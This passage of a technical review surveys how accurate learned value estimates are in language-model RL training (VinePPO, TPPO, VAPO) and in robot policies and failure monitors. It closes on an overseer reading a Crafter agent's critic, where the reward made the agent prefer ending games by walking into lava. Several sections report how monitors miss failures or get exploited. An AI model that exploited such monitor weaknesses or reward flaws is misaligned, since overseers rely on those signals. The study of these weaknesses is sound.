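If the critic's value was 0.6, the token gets an advantage of 0.4 when the answer is right and −0.6 when it is wrong. A wrong value makes training noisier, but on average it doesn't push the model in the wrong direction, because the same value is subtracted whichever token comes next. With a smaller λ, the critic's estimates partly replace the actual result, which reduces noise but means that errors in the critic can favour the wrong tokens.

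For language models, the rollouts are sampled continuations. The standard error of the measured value is at most 3.1 percentage points with 256 continuations and 4.4 with 128.

### VinePPO: a good fit and a poor choice of steps

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) made the first clear measurement of this kind. They trained models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on school word problems and harder competition problems. They split the models' answers into steps, sampled 256 continuations from each step, and compared the average result with the critic's value for that step.

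The critics' explained variance, the share of the variation in true values that their estimates account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9, which is good by the usual standard. But the larger model's critic did badly at comparing next steps on the competition problems. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave its highest value to the step with the highest true value. The critic's success rate stayed near the 20% expected from random choice for most of training and improved only slightly.

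The two results are compatible because most of the variation in value can come from differences between problems. Suppose the model's average chance of success is 0.8 on half the problems and 0.2 on the other half, and that the true values within each problem vary around its average with a standard deviation of 0.12. A critic that outputs only the problem's average has an explained variance of

0.3² / (0.3² + 0.12²) = 0.86

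This critic would look excellent, yet it would give all five next steps the same value.

The share of the critic's values within 0.05 of the measured value rose to 65% during training. This figure is less impressive than it looks, because most of the true values must have been close to 0 or 1, and a critic can get many of those right by recognizing easy problems and hopeless ones. The evidence comes from VinePPO, the method that Kazemnejad and colleagues propose, which has no critic and estimates each value from nine continuations. Nine continuations can only give multiples of 1/9, so the estimate rarely lands within 0.05 of a true value near 0.5. Yet 70% to 90% of VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of the measured value.

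The critic's errors grew as an answer went on. The errors of the nine-continuation estimates shrank, as one would expect when less of the answer remains to be written. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic partly memorised the early steps, which are similar across training answers, and generalised poorly to the more varied later ones.

They also describe the critic as biased, because it often gave high values to states whose true value was near 0 and low values to states whose true value was near 1. These errors alone don't show miscalibration, since a critic that gives 0.5 to every state is perfectly calibrated if half the states have a true value of 0 and the other half have a true value of 1.

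Repeated continuations can also locate the decisive steps. In one problem, the task was to find g(4), given f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x. The model proposed working out f(4), when it should have found the x for which f(x) = 4. That step lowered the estimated chance of success by 0.6, and the other steps left it unchanged. In another answer, two routine lines of arithmetic changed the estimate by −0.3 and +0.4. If each estimate came from nine continuations, the standard error of a change could be as large as 0.24, so sampling noise might explain both changes.

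Training with these estimates gave more accurate models than PPO on both sets of problems. Each training step of the 7-billion-parameter model took 583 seconds, compared with 312 for PPO, but the model matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the total time. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better values, because the PPO runs used λ = 1. Their advantages therefore depended on how each answer happened to end, while VinePPO used the immediate change in value.

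### Why long answers break the critic

Models that reason at length may write thousands of tokens before answering, and training them with plain PPO can fail badly. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems like those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The model's answers became much shorter and its scores fell. Yuan and colleagues traced the failure to two errors in the critic.

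Developers often initialize the critic as a copy of a reward model, a network trained to score finished answers. This network gives low scores to text that breaks off early, so its scores tend to rise as an answer proceeds, whatever the answer contains. PPO treats each rise as a sign of a good token. If the score rises by 0.001 per token and λ is 0.95, a token far from the end gets an undeserved advantage of 0.001/(1 − 0.95) = 0.02, and tokens near the end get a smaller one. Yuan and colleagues conclude that this preference for early tokens pushed the model toward short answers.

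The other error came from bootstrapping. With λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, in the training target of a token 100 places from the end. For a token 1,000 places from it, the weight is practically zero, so the critic learns almost entirely from its own later estimates.

Yuan and colleagues corrected the critic's starting point by training it on complete answers from a fixed policy before PPO began. They corrected its training targets by setting λ to 1 for the critic, so that it learned from final results, and keeping a smaller λ for the policy. With answers limited to about 8,000 tokens, the trained model solved 41.9% of AIME problems, compared with 5.6% with plain PPO and 29.4% without separate λ settings.

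The score depended on how long the critic trained before PPO began. After 100 steps of PPO, it was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic training, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. The critic's loss fell quickly at first, then slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the slow phase as the critic learning which tokens are advantageous, but it could equally have been learning which problems are hard, since that also lowers the loss. They call their method Value-Calibrated PPO, but they judged it by exam scores, not by comparing the critic's values with repeated continuations.

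Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, added several more changes, including a λ that depends on the length l of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × l)

This gives 0.8 for an answer of 100 tokens and 0.98 for one of 1,000, so each token's advantage mainly reflects value changes over the next 5% of the answer. The table shows scores on the 2024 AIME, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem.

| Training method | Score |
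|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| VAPO without preliminary training of the critic | 11 |
| VAPO without separate settings of λ | 33 |
| VAPO without the length-dependent λ | 45 |
| DAPO, which has no critic | 50 |

These exam scores are indirect evidence that the critic's value changes carried some information, though they don't measure how often the changes were right. With the length-dependent λ, the final reward has a weight of about two billionths in the advantage of the first token. The training signal for early tokens therefore comes almost entirely from the critic's value changes, and training should have suffered if those had been pure noise.

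### Testing rises and falls within an answer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that attacked KataGo, tested the changes directly in *TPPO*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO on about 30,000 mathematics problems and examined it every 100 updates, up to 500. At each stage, the current model wrote eight answers to each of 64 training problems. The team then sampled 128 continuations from each of nine points in every answer, spaced evenly from 10% to 90% of its length. They did the same for a model trained with their own method, for a total of 5.9 million continuations.

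Each answer has eight intervals between neighbouring points. The test counted how often the critic's value moved in the same direction as the measured chance of success over an interval. It left out intervals in which the measured chance didn't change, which were about a third of the total at the first stage and half at the last. The PPO critic got the direction right in 50.3% of the remaining intervals after 100 updates and in 45.9%, worse than random guessing, after 500.

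The critic can miss a very large change in the chance of success. While solving an equation, the model correctly wrote that sin²x = 0 in the case a = 0, then claimed that the only solution is x = 0, although sin²x is also zero at the other multiples of π. The measured chance of success fell by 0.992 (127/128) after this claim, so all or all but one of the continuations were right before it, and at most one was right after it. The critic's value rose by 0.036. In another answer, a correct step in a counting problem raised the chance of success by 0.43, but the critic's value fell.

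Such mistakes distort the training signal. With λ = 1 and a wrong final answer, each token's advantage is the negative of the value estimated just before it. Accurate values would give the false claim an advantage close to −1 and the tokens after it an advantage close to 0, because a correct answer was already unlikely by then. The PPO critic's values instead gave the later tokens slightly more negative advantages than the claim.

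Sampling noise can't fully explain the low scores. If the true chance of success is the same at both ends of an interval, the measured change is random, and even a perfect critic would match its direction only half the time. If every interval were like this, about a third of the measured changes would exceed one standard error. After 500 updates, two thirds of the PPO model's nonzero changes exceeded one standard error, which means many of them reflected real changes in the chance of success.

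The test counts a change of 0.02 as much as one of 0.9, so it can't show whether the critic does better on large changes. It also gives no credit for a late reaction. If an answer goes wrong between the 30% and 40% marks but the critic's value drops only between 40% and 50%, the critic fails in the first interval and gains nothing in the second, where the true value may no longer change. AlphaGo's estimate was similarly late in the fourth game against Lee Sedol.

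### How one token changes the odds

Wang and colleagues wanted a critic that represents these changes directly, and they started from Bayes' rule. Let V be the value before a token. Let p₁ be the probability of that token among continuations that end up right, and p₀ its probability among those that end up wrong. The value after the token is the share of right continuations among those that contain it:

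V′ = V p₁ / (V p₁ + (1 − V) p₀)

The corresponding chance of failure is

1 − V′ = (1 − V) p₀ / (V p₁ + (1 − V) p₀)

Dividing one by the other removes the common denominator and gives a rule for the odds of success:

V′/(1 − V′) = V/(1 − V) × p₁/p₀

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds after the token equal the log-odds before it plus ln(p₁/p₀).

Suppose the value is 0.5 and the model writes a token that is twice as likely in successful answers as in failed ones. The odds of success go from 1 to 2, so the value rises to 0.67. The same token raises a value of 0.9 to 0.95 and a value of 0.1 to 0.18. In each case the log-odds rise by ln 2 ≈ 0.69. For a passage of several tokens, the likelihood ratios multiply. A passage that lowers the value from 0.99 to 0.01 must be 99 × 99 ≈ 9,800 times as likely in failed answers as in successful ones.

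The identity is exact for a fixed policy with a reward of 0 or 1 and no discounting, as long as the value is strictly between 0 and 1 and the token can occur both in answers that earn 0 and in answers that earn 1. It describes the true values, regardless of how the critic is designed.

In the new method, Tracking-Value PPO (TPPO), the critic outputs one number per token. The running total of these numbers is the log-odds, which a sigmoid converts to a value between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues train these values on the final result with cross-entropy, so individual steps don't need labels. Each number affects every later value, so training adjusts it according to the errors in all of them. The numbers may not match the true ln(p₁/p₀), because many different sets of numbers can fit the final results about equally well.

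### Large gains in accuracy, small gains in direction

TPPO produced better models than PPO. With eight answers per problem during training, it raised average accuracy on seven sets of mathematics problems from 34.6% to 41.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 37.5% to 45.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on scientific programming scored 2.4 to 15.5 percentage points higher with TPPO than with PPO on each of five coding tests.

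The critic's accuracy on direction improved far less. To compare critics fairly, Wang and colleagues held the policy fixed and trained three critics on its answers.

| Critic | Direction right, all nonzero changes | Direction right, changes above one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, squared error | 50.5% | 51.2% |
| Standard, cross-entropy | 50.7% | 51.1% |
| TPPO, cross-entropy | 52.7% | 53.9% |

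TPPO's 52.7% has a 95% confidence interval of 51.7% to 53.8%, so its critic is better than chance, but it still gets the direction of nearly half the changes wrong. The gap between the two methods was wider when each critic trained along with its own policy (6.8 points after 500 updates), mostly because the PPO critic had fallen below 50%.

Wang and colleagues also report that TPPO's advantages had the right sign 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's at the last four stages. This result is only weak evidence that TPPO's critic is more accurate. With λ = 1, the advantage is the final reward minus the value. TPPO's values always lie between 0 and 1, so the advantage is positive for every right answer and negative for every wrong one, even if the values don't depend on the text. A standard scalar head can give the advantage the wrong sign by outputting a value above 1 for a right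 answer or below 0 for a wrong one.

The higher accuracy may therefore come more from better value estimates than from detecting mistakes. Training a standard PPO critic with cross-entropy and a sigmoid also improved the model, though less than TPPO did. TPPO's values were also closer to the measured ones at every point in answers to AIME problems, although their errors still grew toward the end. Other changes to the training loss can improve the values too. *Start Classifying* (2026) reports that a categorical critic, which resembles C51, gives better estimates for unfinished answers than a scalar one.

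### Training without a critic

Many developers avoid these problems by training without a critic. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each question, and every token of answer i gets the same advantage:

advantage = (reward of answer i − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose two of eight answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so every token of a right answer gets 1.73 and every token of a wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the group provides no signal. A related method, RLOO, compares each answer with the average of the other seven and does not divide by the standard deviation. This keeps an answer's own reward out of its baseline, so the estimated direction of improvement is correct on average. In this example, a right answer would get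 1 − 1/7 = 0.86 and a wrong one 0 − 2/7 = −0.29.

GRPO's group average estimates the value of the question before the model has written anything, so it accounts for the problem's difficulty but treats good and bad steps in the same answer alike. GRPO also saves memory because it doesn't train a critic. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Kazemnejad and colleagues needed 112 gigabytes for the critic and the data structures used to train it. Without a critic, however, an overseer has no learned value estimates to inspect.

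The experiments in *TPPO* compare methods that use different amounts of information about the answer. One of them, SPPO, trains a value network but uses only the network's estimate for the question, which it applies to every token.

| Method | Source of the value estimate | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Average of eight answers | 35.4% | 38.5% |
| SPPO | Network, question only | 35.6% | 38.0% |
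| PPO | Critic, every token | 34.6% | 37.5% |
| VAPO | Critic, every token | 32.0% | 37.6% |
| TPPO | Critic with running total | 41.6% | 45.9% |

PPO's critic had access to the unfinished answer, but models trained with it were no better than those trained with an estimate based on the question alone. VAPO's large advantage over plain PPO also disappeared. Part of the reason may be that the PPO runs here already used λ = 1, so the critic learned from final results and was not affected by the fading reward that VAPO was designed to correct. The critic's near-random accuracy in predicting direction must then have had another cause.

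### Difficulty, progress and the moment of error

A critic could help a reader by predicting how likely the model is to solve a problem, estimating the chance of success partway through an answer, or showing where the answer goes wrong. The evidence for these three uses differs greatly.

Critics are good at predicting how difficult a problem is. Early in an answer, the mathematics critic in *Unlocking the Critic*, described in the first section, could predict difficulty but could hardly rank attempts at the same problem. The high explained variance in *VinePPO* could also come from predicting difficulty. A model trained with only an estimate of difficulty did as well as one trained with a full critic. Wang and colleagues ran their main test on training problems, whose difficulty the critic could have memorised.

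The evidence is mixed on how well critics estimate the chance of success partway through an answer. The critic in *Unlocking the Critic* ranked attempts at the same problem fairly well later in the attempts, so it had learned something about the answers themselves. But the critic in *VinePPO* became less accurate as answers went on, and many of its accurate values were probably for problems that the model almost always or almost never solved.

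There is little evidence that critics can identify the step where an answer goes wrong. The critic in *VinePPO* was near chance at picking the best of five next steps, and the best critic in *TPPO* predicted the direction of change correctly 53.9% of the time. The later success of the critic in *Unlocking the Critic* is consistent with these results, because a critic whose value falls slowly after a mistake can separate good attempts from bad ones thousands of tokens later without showing where they diverged. Someone watching such a value for a sudden drop would miss many errors and could look for others in the wrong place.

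### The critic as a confidence estimate

Reading the critic only once, when the answer is complete, makes fewer demands on it. Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues (2026), in *From Critic to Confidence*, trained Qwen models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters to estimate the carbohydrates in a described meal or the price of a product. They chose a reward that depends on the size of the error, so that the critic would learn to predict how accurate an answer is. In one version, the reward for an error of e grams or dollars is proportional to

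exp(−e²/200)

and the critic's output, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, serves as the model's confidence. An error of 7.5 grams corresponds to 0.75 and one of 30 grams to 0.01. The confidence is an expected reward, not the probability of being right. A score of 0.75 could mean an error that is always about 7.5 grams, or an exact answer three times in four and a wild one otherwise.

Dhaliwal and colleagues measured how well confidence identifies the less accurate answers. They removed answers starting with the least confident and plotted the average error of the rest. They drew a second curve by removing the answers with the largest errors first. The area between the curves, known as AUSE, is zero if confidence ranks the answers perfectly. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The alternatives were asking the model for its confidence and computing it from the probabilities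 of the tokens in its answer.

| Test | Average error | AUSE, critic | AUSE, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals described in English | 10.4 g | 2.58 | 4.00 |
| Meals described in five other languages | 24.6 g | 5.76 | 9.17 |
| Household appliances | $13.60 | 2.52 | 8.36 |
| Electronics | $15.79 | 3.66 | 10.25 |

The critic gave the best ranking in every test, including those on languages and products outside the training data. Reading its output added only 2.4% to the time needed for an answer. The special reward wasn't essential, since a critic trained with a simple reward for being close enough had an AUSE of 2.93 on English meals and 2.94 on appliances. Dhaliwal and colleagues chose among saved critics by their AUSE on validation data, which probably helped a little.

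As with the mathematics critics, some of this success may come from the critic recognizing hard questions. A large mixed meal is harder to estimate than a banana, and a critic can rank the two without checking the model's arithmetic. Comparing several answers to the same question would show whether the critic can also tell a careful estimate from a careless one.

AUSE also measures only ranking, so it can't establish calibration. For languages other than English, AUSE more than doubled, but so did the average error, and AUSE grows when all errors grow because it is an area between curves of average error. As a share of the average error, AUSE was 25% for English and 23% for the other languages, so the ranking held up well. A calibrated critic would have lowered its confidence to match the larger errors, but AUSE could have been exactly the same if the critic had kept its scores as high as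 they were for English meals.

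## Robots: value estimates when the body or the scene changes

Researchers can't restart a physical robot thousands of times to check a value estimate, as they can with a game or a language model's unfinished answer. The robot's body and surroundings also change between runs. Most of the evidence about robots therefore comes from simulations and recorded runs. In one simulation study, a critic kept predicting high values for altered robot bodies after their actual returns had fallen sharply.

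### Few trials and no exact restarts

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, lists slow interaction, costly resets, equipment wear and delayed rewards among the difficulties of training on physical robots. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes training up to 96 robots at once on tasks such as packaging phones. People labelled every run as a success or failure and reset the scene afterwards. With 96 robots running, a local fault occurred every 22 minutes on average.

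The project then tested each final policy in 120 trials per task. At a success rate of 90%, this gives a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. But a reliability diagram with ten equal groups would have only 12 trials per point, each with a standard error that could be as high as 14 percentage points.

Repeated rollouts from a single state are even less practical. Prasad's audit restarted the game from each state 4,000 times. At 200 seconds per run, a robot would need more than nine days to test one state this way. No two restarts would be identical, because cloth falls differently each time and parts wear.

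*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses a coarser test, the rank correlation between a policy's average uncertainty at the start of each task and the task's success rate over several starting positions. This measures how well uncertainty ranks the tasks by success rate, not whether it is calibrated.

### Redesigning a robot with a frozen critic

In *Shape Your Body*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) trained a policy and a critic on simulated legged robots that had to walk at commanded speeds. The robots' masses, dimensions, joints and motors varied at random, and both networks received a description of the body. Bohlinger and Peters then froze the networks and used the critic to improve the body. They calculated how a small change in each design parameter would affect the predicted value, adjusted all the parameters in the direction that raised it, and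 repeated this 50 times. A penalty kept the design close to the original robot.

The researchers exaggerated the redesign's changes to find where the critic fails. In the table, 0 is the original body, 1 is the redesign, and 2 is a body with every change doubled. The MIT Humanoid has 514 design parameters, and Golem, a six-legged robot, has 688. The predicted value discounts future rewards but the return doesn't, so readers can compare how the two change but not their absolute values. Disagreement is how much the predictions of the critic's three value heads differ.

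| Size of change | Humanoid, return | Humanoid, predicted value | Humanoid, disagreement | Golem, return | Golem, predicted value | Golem, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.4 | 5.32 | 0.00 | 19.7 | 4.96 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 30.7 | 5.41 | 0.00 | 19.8 | 5.08 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 31.4 | 5.46 | 0.01 | 21.2 | 5.20 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 30.6 | 5.48 | 0.02 | 9.6 | 5.34 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 5.03 | 0.16 | 5.0 | 2.20 | 1.26 |
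| 8 | 0.0 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.0 | 0.74 | 0.46 |

Predicted value and return both rise until the changes are doubled. When the changes are tripled, Golem's return falls by more than half, but its predicted value is the highest in the series. At five times the original changes, the humanoid's return is 86% lower than in the previous row, while its predicted value is only 8% lower.

Disagreement among the heads rises before the return collapses. Golem's disagreement rises from 0.01 to 0.08 while its return is still improving, and the humanoid's reaches 0.02 in the last row before its return drops. But no single threshold would work for every robot. The unaltered Golem also has a disagreement of 0.02, and the four-legged Go2 has a disagreement of 0.12 when its return is highest. Bohlinger and Peters tried limiting the search by disagreement instead of distance, but disagreement was sometimes low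 for designs that failed catastrophically. The heads share part of a network and learn from the same data, so they can share errors, like the paired critics discussed earlier.

The search favors designs whose value the critic overestimates. The next table compares designs found with and without the distance penalty, with results averaged over three starting designs per robot.

| Robot | Predicted value, with penalty | Return, with penalty | Predicted value, no penalty | Return, no penalty |
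|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 | 5.8 | 41.8 | 6.2 | 8.7 |
| Humanoid | 5.4 | 31.4 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| Golem | 5.2 | 20.0 | 5.5 | 2.8 |

For all three robots, the critic gave the higher value to the much worse design. For random designs, however, the predicted value fell along with the return as the designs moved further from the original Go2. The average return fell from 40.1 to 19.0 and the predicted value from 5.60 to 2.35. Bohlinger and Peters conclude that the critic is well calibrated on average and that the search exploits errors in particular regions. KataGo's adversary similarly caused rare errors to occur often by steering games toward them.

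However, the evidence for good average calibration is limited. It comes from three random designs per robot, and the predicted values and returns are on different scales. For the humanoid, the return fell from 27.9 to 13.1 between the two smallest distances tested, while the predicted value fell only from 5.32 to 5.24. Nobody has built the redesigned bodies, so their performance outside the simulator is unknown.

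### A value function for laundry and espresso

In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence trained a value function on data from real robots. The π∗0.6 model is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso.

A separate network, the value function, predicts how many steps remain until the robot succeeds. It expresses this as a negative fraction of the longest run's length for that task, so 0 means the task is complete. Failed runs get low values. The network outputs a probability distribution over 201 bins, similar to C51's, but learns from the final outcome of each run instead of bootstrapping.

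The average of this distribution combines speed with risk. A value of −0.4 could mean certain success after 40% of the maximum time. If a failure counts as −1, it could also mean a 75% chance of success after 20% of the maximum time and a 25% chance of failure, since 0.75 × (−0.2) + 0.25 × (−1) = −0.4. The full distribution could distinguish these cases, but the training method uses only the average. It labels an action positive if the value improved by more than a set threshold, and negative otherwise. The policy learns from both kinds of action, with the label as an input, and then runs with the label set to positive.

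Amin and colleagues checked the value function by plotting its output during example runs, where it fell at visible mistakes and rose as the robot made progress. Training the policy on the robots' own runs and on human corrections more than doubled the number of espressos and varied laundry items completed per hour, and roughly halved the failure rate. A simpler laundry task is better evidence for the value function because it involved no human corrections. Output per hour on that task was 50% higher after two rounds of 300 runs each.

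A value estimate that rises during a successful run is weak evidence that the model tracks progress, because an estimate based only on elapsed time would rise too. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested robot value models on 15 simulated and 20 real tasks, including runs with a different robot or with changed lighting and clutter. Models could follow forward progress well and still respond poorly when a task moved backwards. In one example, the predicted value rose while a recording played in reverse. These weaknesses persisted when the robot or the scene changed.

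The main text of *π∗0.6* doesn't compare predictions with outcomes across many runs, either for steps remaining or for failure rates, in familiar or new scenes. One round of box assembly produced 600 autonomous runs with known outcomes. If the value function had not trained on them, splitting them into ten groups of 60 would have given success rates with standard errors of at most 6.5 percentage points. The value function learns from a mixture of human demonstrations and runs by earlier policies, so if a new policy fails half as often as the one before it, forecasts based on the earlier runs will probably be too pessimistic.

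### Success forecasts on recorded runs

In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts of success with outcomes on real robots. They trained small networks to predict success from either a frozen vision-language-action (VLA) model's internal activations or its action probabilities. As in the first section, the ideal forecast is the policy's value.

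One set of recordings covers 13 pick-and-place tasks on a Franka robot arm, with 30 successes and 30 failures per task. A constant forecast of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25. Because every task has the same success rate, recognizing difficult tasks can't improve on this score, although it could for the language-model critics.

| Input to the forecast | Training target | Brier score, training tasks | Brier score, new tasks |
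|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Final result | 0.220 | 0.288 |
| Activations | Next estimate (bootstrapping) | 0.150 | 0.215 |
| Action probabilities | Final result | 0.237 | 0.243 |
| Action probabilities | Next estimate (bootstrapping) | 0.204 | 0.228 |

On new tasks, the first network scored 0.288, worse than the constant forecast. Its reliability term must be at least 0.288 − 0.25 = 0.038, or a typical error of about 20 percentage points. Bootstrapping lowered the score to 0.215 and raised the AUC from 0.57 to 0.68. Bootstrapping here avoids the overestimation seen in Q-learning because the policy is fixed and the target doesn't take a maximum over actions.

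A forecast calibrated on these recordings would still need correcting before use, because half of the recorded runs are failures. Suppose the deployed robot succeeds 95% of the time, and its successes and failures look like those in the recordings. The odds of success before any evidence are then 19 to 1 instead of 1 to 1, so a forecast of 50% should become 95%.

### Reading OpenVLA's activations before a failure

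OpenVLA, an open-source vision-language-action model, learned by imitating demonstrations and has no value head. Its confidence in its actions is a poor substitute for a value estimate. In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) found that this confidence ranked successful runs above failed ones with an AUC of 0.45, slightly worse than chance. Training the model on the outcomes of its runs raised the AUC to 0.74, but its success rate fell from 58% to 55%. A linear readout of the original model's activations reached 0.64 without changing its behaviour, and the difference between the two methods' AUCs could be due to chance.

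In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) looked for signs of failure in OpenVLA's activations when the camera image changed. In simulation, the robot completed 57 of 100 runs with clear images and 17 of 100 with a black rectangle over part of the image. Mahato and Ren recorded one layer's activations at every step and fitted a probe, a logistic regression that estimates whether a failure is near.

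Within failed runs, the probe ranked the last 15 steps before the failure above other steps with an AUC of 0.972. Ranking steps by how much the model's actions varied under small changes to the image did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.496. When Mahato and Ren applied the same probe to runs with a shifted camera image, its AUC fell to 0.689.

The high score doesn't show that the probe can predict failures in new runs. Mahato and Ren fitted and tested it on the same tasks with the same starting positions. The main test used only failed runs, so it measured how well the probe predicted when a run would fail, not whether it would. If no specific mistake was logged, the time limit was used as the failure time, so a probe that only tracked elapsed time could also do well. A third change, to the image's colours, couldn't test the probe because all 100 runs succeeded, which is odd because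 43 runs with clear images had failed.

The probe also produced too many warnings. Mahato and Ren set the threshold so that 5% of steps with clear images would exceed it, and the probe then gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run. Some may have been justified, since OpenVLA often fails even with clear images, but an operator would have had to respond several times in a typical run.

### A better policy with less visible failures

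A monitor's accuracy can also change because the policy improves. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm that places a cube in a tray. A vision-language model, Qwen3.8-27B, used the final image from a low front camera to judge whether the robot had succeeded. Training used only successes confirmed by the simulator, not the model's judgments.

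Guan and colleagues focused on "hovers", in which the gripper is still holding the cube above the tray floor. The table shows averages over 20 repetitions. The middle column shows a control in which they refitted the policy to all its runs, including failures.

| Measure | Untrained | Refitted to all runs | Trained on successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| Runs ending in a hover | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
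| Hovers judged successful | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Runs ending in a hover judged successful | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |

Training made undetected hovers much rarer, but the judge missed a larger share of the hovers that remained. Most of that increase is due to the tray's rim, which can hide the gap under the cube when the cube is below the rim. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it.

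With the untrained policy, 31% of hovers were below the rim, and the judge accepted 86% of these and 6% of the rest. After training, 52% were below the rim. If the acceptance rates had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been

0.52 × 86% + 0.48 × 6% ≈ 48%

The actual rate, pooled across all repetitions, was 49%. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from a change in the mix of failures that the same judge was given.

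Refitting to all runs raised the acceptance rate by 10.3 of the 18.9 percentage points, so learning to succeed was only part of the cause. The controller also used the same height settings whether it released the cube or kept holding it, so learning to release lower probably also made it hover lower when it kept holding the cube. A neural policy might not link the two. Guan and colleagues established the main result with only one judge, one task and one camera view.

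The probe and the image judge are not value heads, since neither learned to predict the policy's return. They also use different information.

| Signal | Input | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Critic in *Shape Your Body* | Simulated state and description of the body | Discounted future reward |
| Value function in *π∗0.6* | Camera images and instruction | Steps left until success |
| Probe on OpenVLA | Activations of one layer | Whether a failure is near |
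| Image judge | Final image | Whether the task succeeded |

The probe can respond while the robot is still moving, but it can use only information that the policy's network has encoded. The judge doesn't depend on that network, but it evaluates a run only after the run ends, and only from what is in the camera's view. A value function using the same camera would also have difficulty detecting a gap behind the rim.

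### How often an alarm is right

An operator also needs to know how many alarms will be false, which depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose a robot fails in 5% of 1,000 runs, and a monitor catches 80% of the failures but raises a false alarm in 10% of the successful runs.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Successful runs | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

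Only 40 of the 135 alarms (30%) are right. Most alarms would be right only if the false-alarm rate fell below 4.2%. The monitor is still informative, because the chance of failure is 30% after an alarm and 1.2% without one. On a test set with equal numbers of successes and failures, like the Franka recordings, 89% of its alarms would be right.

If the policy improves until only 1% of runs fail, then in 1,000 runs the monitor catches 8 of 10 failures and raises 99 false alarms, so 7% of its alarms are correct. If the remaining failures are also harder to detect and the monitor catches only half of them, 5% of its alarms are correct. Even then, the number of missed failures per 1,000 runs falls from 10 to 5.

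## Reading a critic to oversee an agent: the Crafter experiment

A critic predicts the reward used in training, which may differ from what an overseer wants, whereas the robot monitors in the previous section predicted failure at tasks people had defined. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, examined the critic of an agent that plays Crafter, a small survival game. The agent ended 69% of its games by walking into lava, and the critic's value was usually negative just before it did. They concluded that the reward had made ending the game preferable to playing on.

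### Changing one feature at a time

Crafter is a simplified, two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Each game takes place on a new map, where the agent gathers materials, makes tools, fights zombies and has to eat, drink and sleep. It earns a reward of 1 the first time it reaches each of 22 achievements. One of the hardest is collecting a diamond, which requires an iron pickaxe. The agent also earns 0.1 for each health point it gains and loses 0.1 for each one it loses. Health has a maximum of 9 and falls when food, water or energy runs out. The game ends when health reaches zero or the agent enters lava.

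Naderi and colleagues trained the agent with PPO, the method described earlier for language models, and studied a copy saved after 10 billion steps. This copy played 10,000 new games, for a total of 9.4 million steps.

The experiment tested what affects the critic's value by changing one or two features of states from these games and comparing the values of the versions. The rules of the game imply which version should be worth most. In the diamond test, the agent faces a diamond and carries an iron pickaxe. The altered versions remove the pickaxe, replace the diamond with stone, or do both. The original should have the highest value, because it is the only version in which the agent can collect the diamond on its next move. The test left out states in which the agent had the materials to make another pickaxe.

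| Expected result | Cases | Critic agreed | Random values would agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond with iron pickaxe is worth most | 3,483 | 95.6% | 25% |
| Iron with stone pickaxe is worth most | 6,567 | 87.7% | 25% |
| Ripe plant is worth more than unripe plant | 1,883 | 99.3% | 50% |
| Late-game possessions lower the value | 10,000 | 89.1% | 25% |
| Visible water adds most when health and water are low | 9,473 | 82.3% | 23% |
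| Visible cows add most when health and food are low | 9,692 | 83.2% | 23% |

The critic did far better than random values would, but a critic could pass the diamond and iron tests by valuing each item separately. For example, if it adds 0.2 for any visible diamond and 0.1 for any iron pickaxe, the state with both still gets the highest value. A stricter test would check whether the pickaxe adds more value when a diamond is present than when it is absent.

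The fourth test gives some evidence that the critic does connect them. It swapped the agent's possessions between an early state and a late state from each game. Late-game possessions lowered the value in both states in 89.1% of games, so owning more things doesn't generally raise the value. The agent has no memory of earlier steps, but its possessions are good evidence of which one-time rewards it has already collected. In a game that Naderi and colleagues plot, the value starts high, falls as the agent collects rewards, and is close to zero by step 300. It rises briefly when the agent finds a diamond at about step 610.

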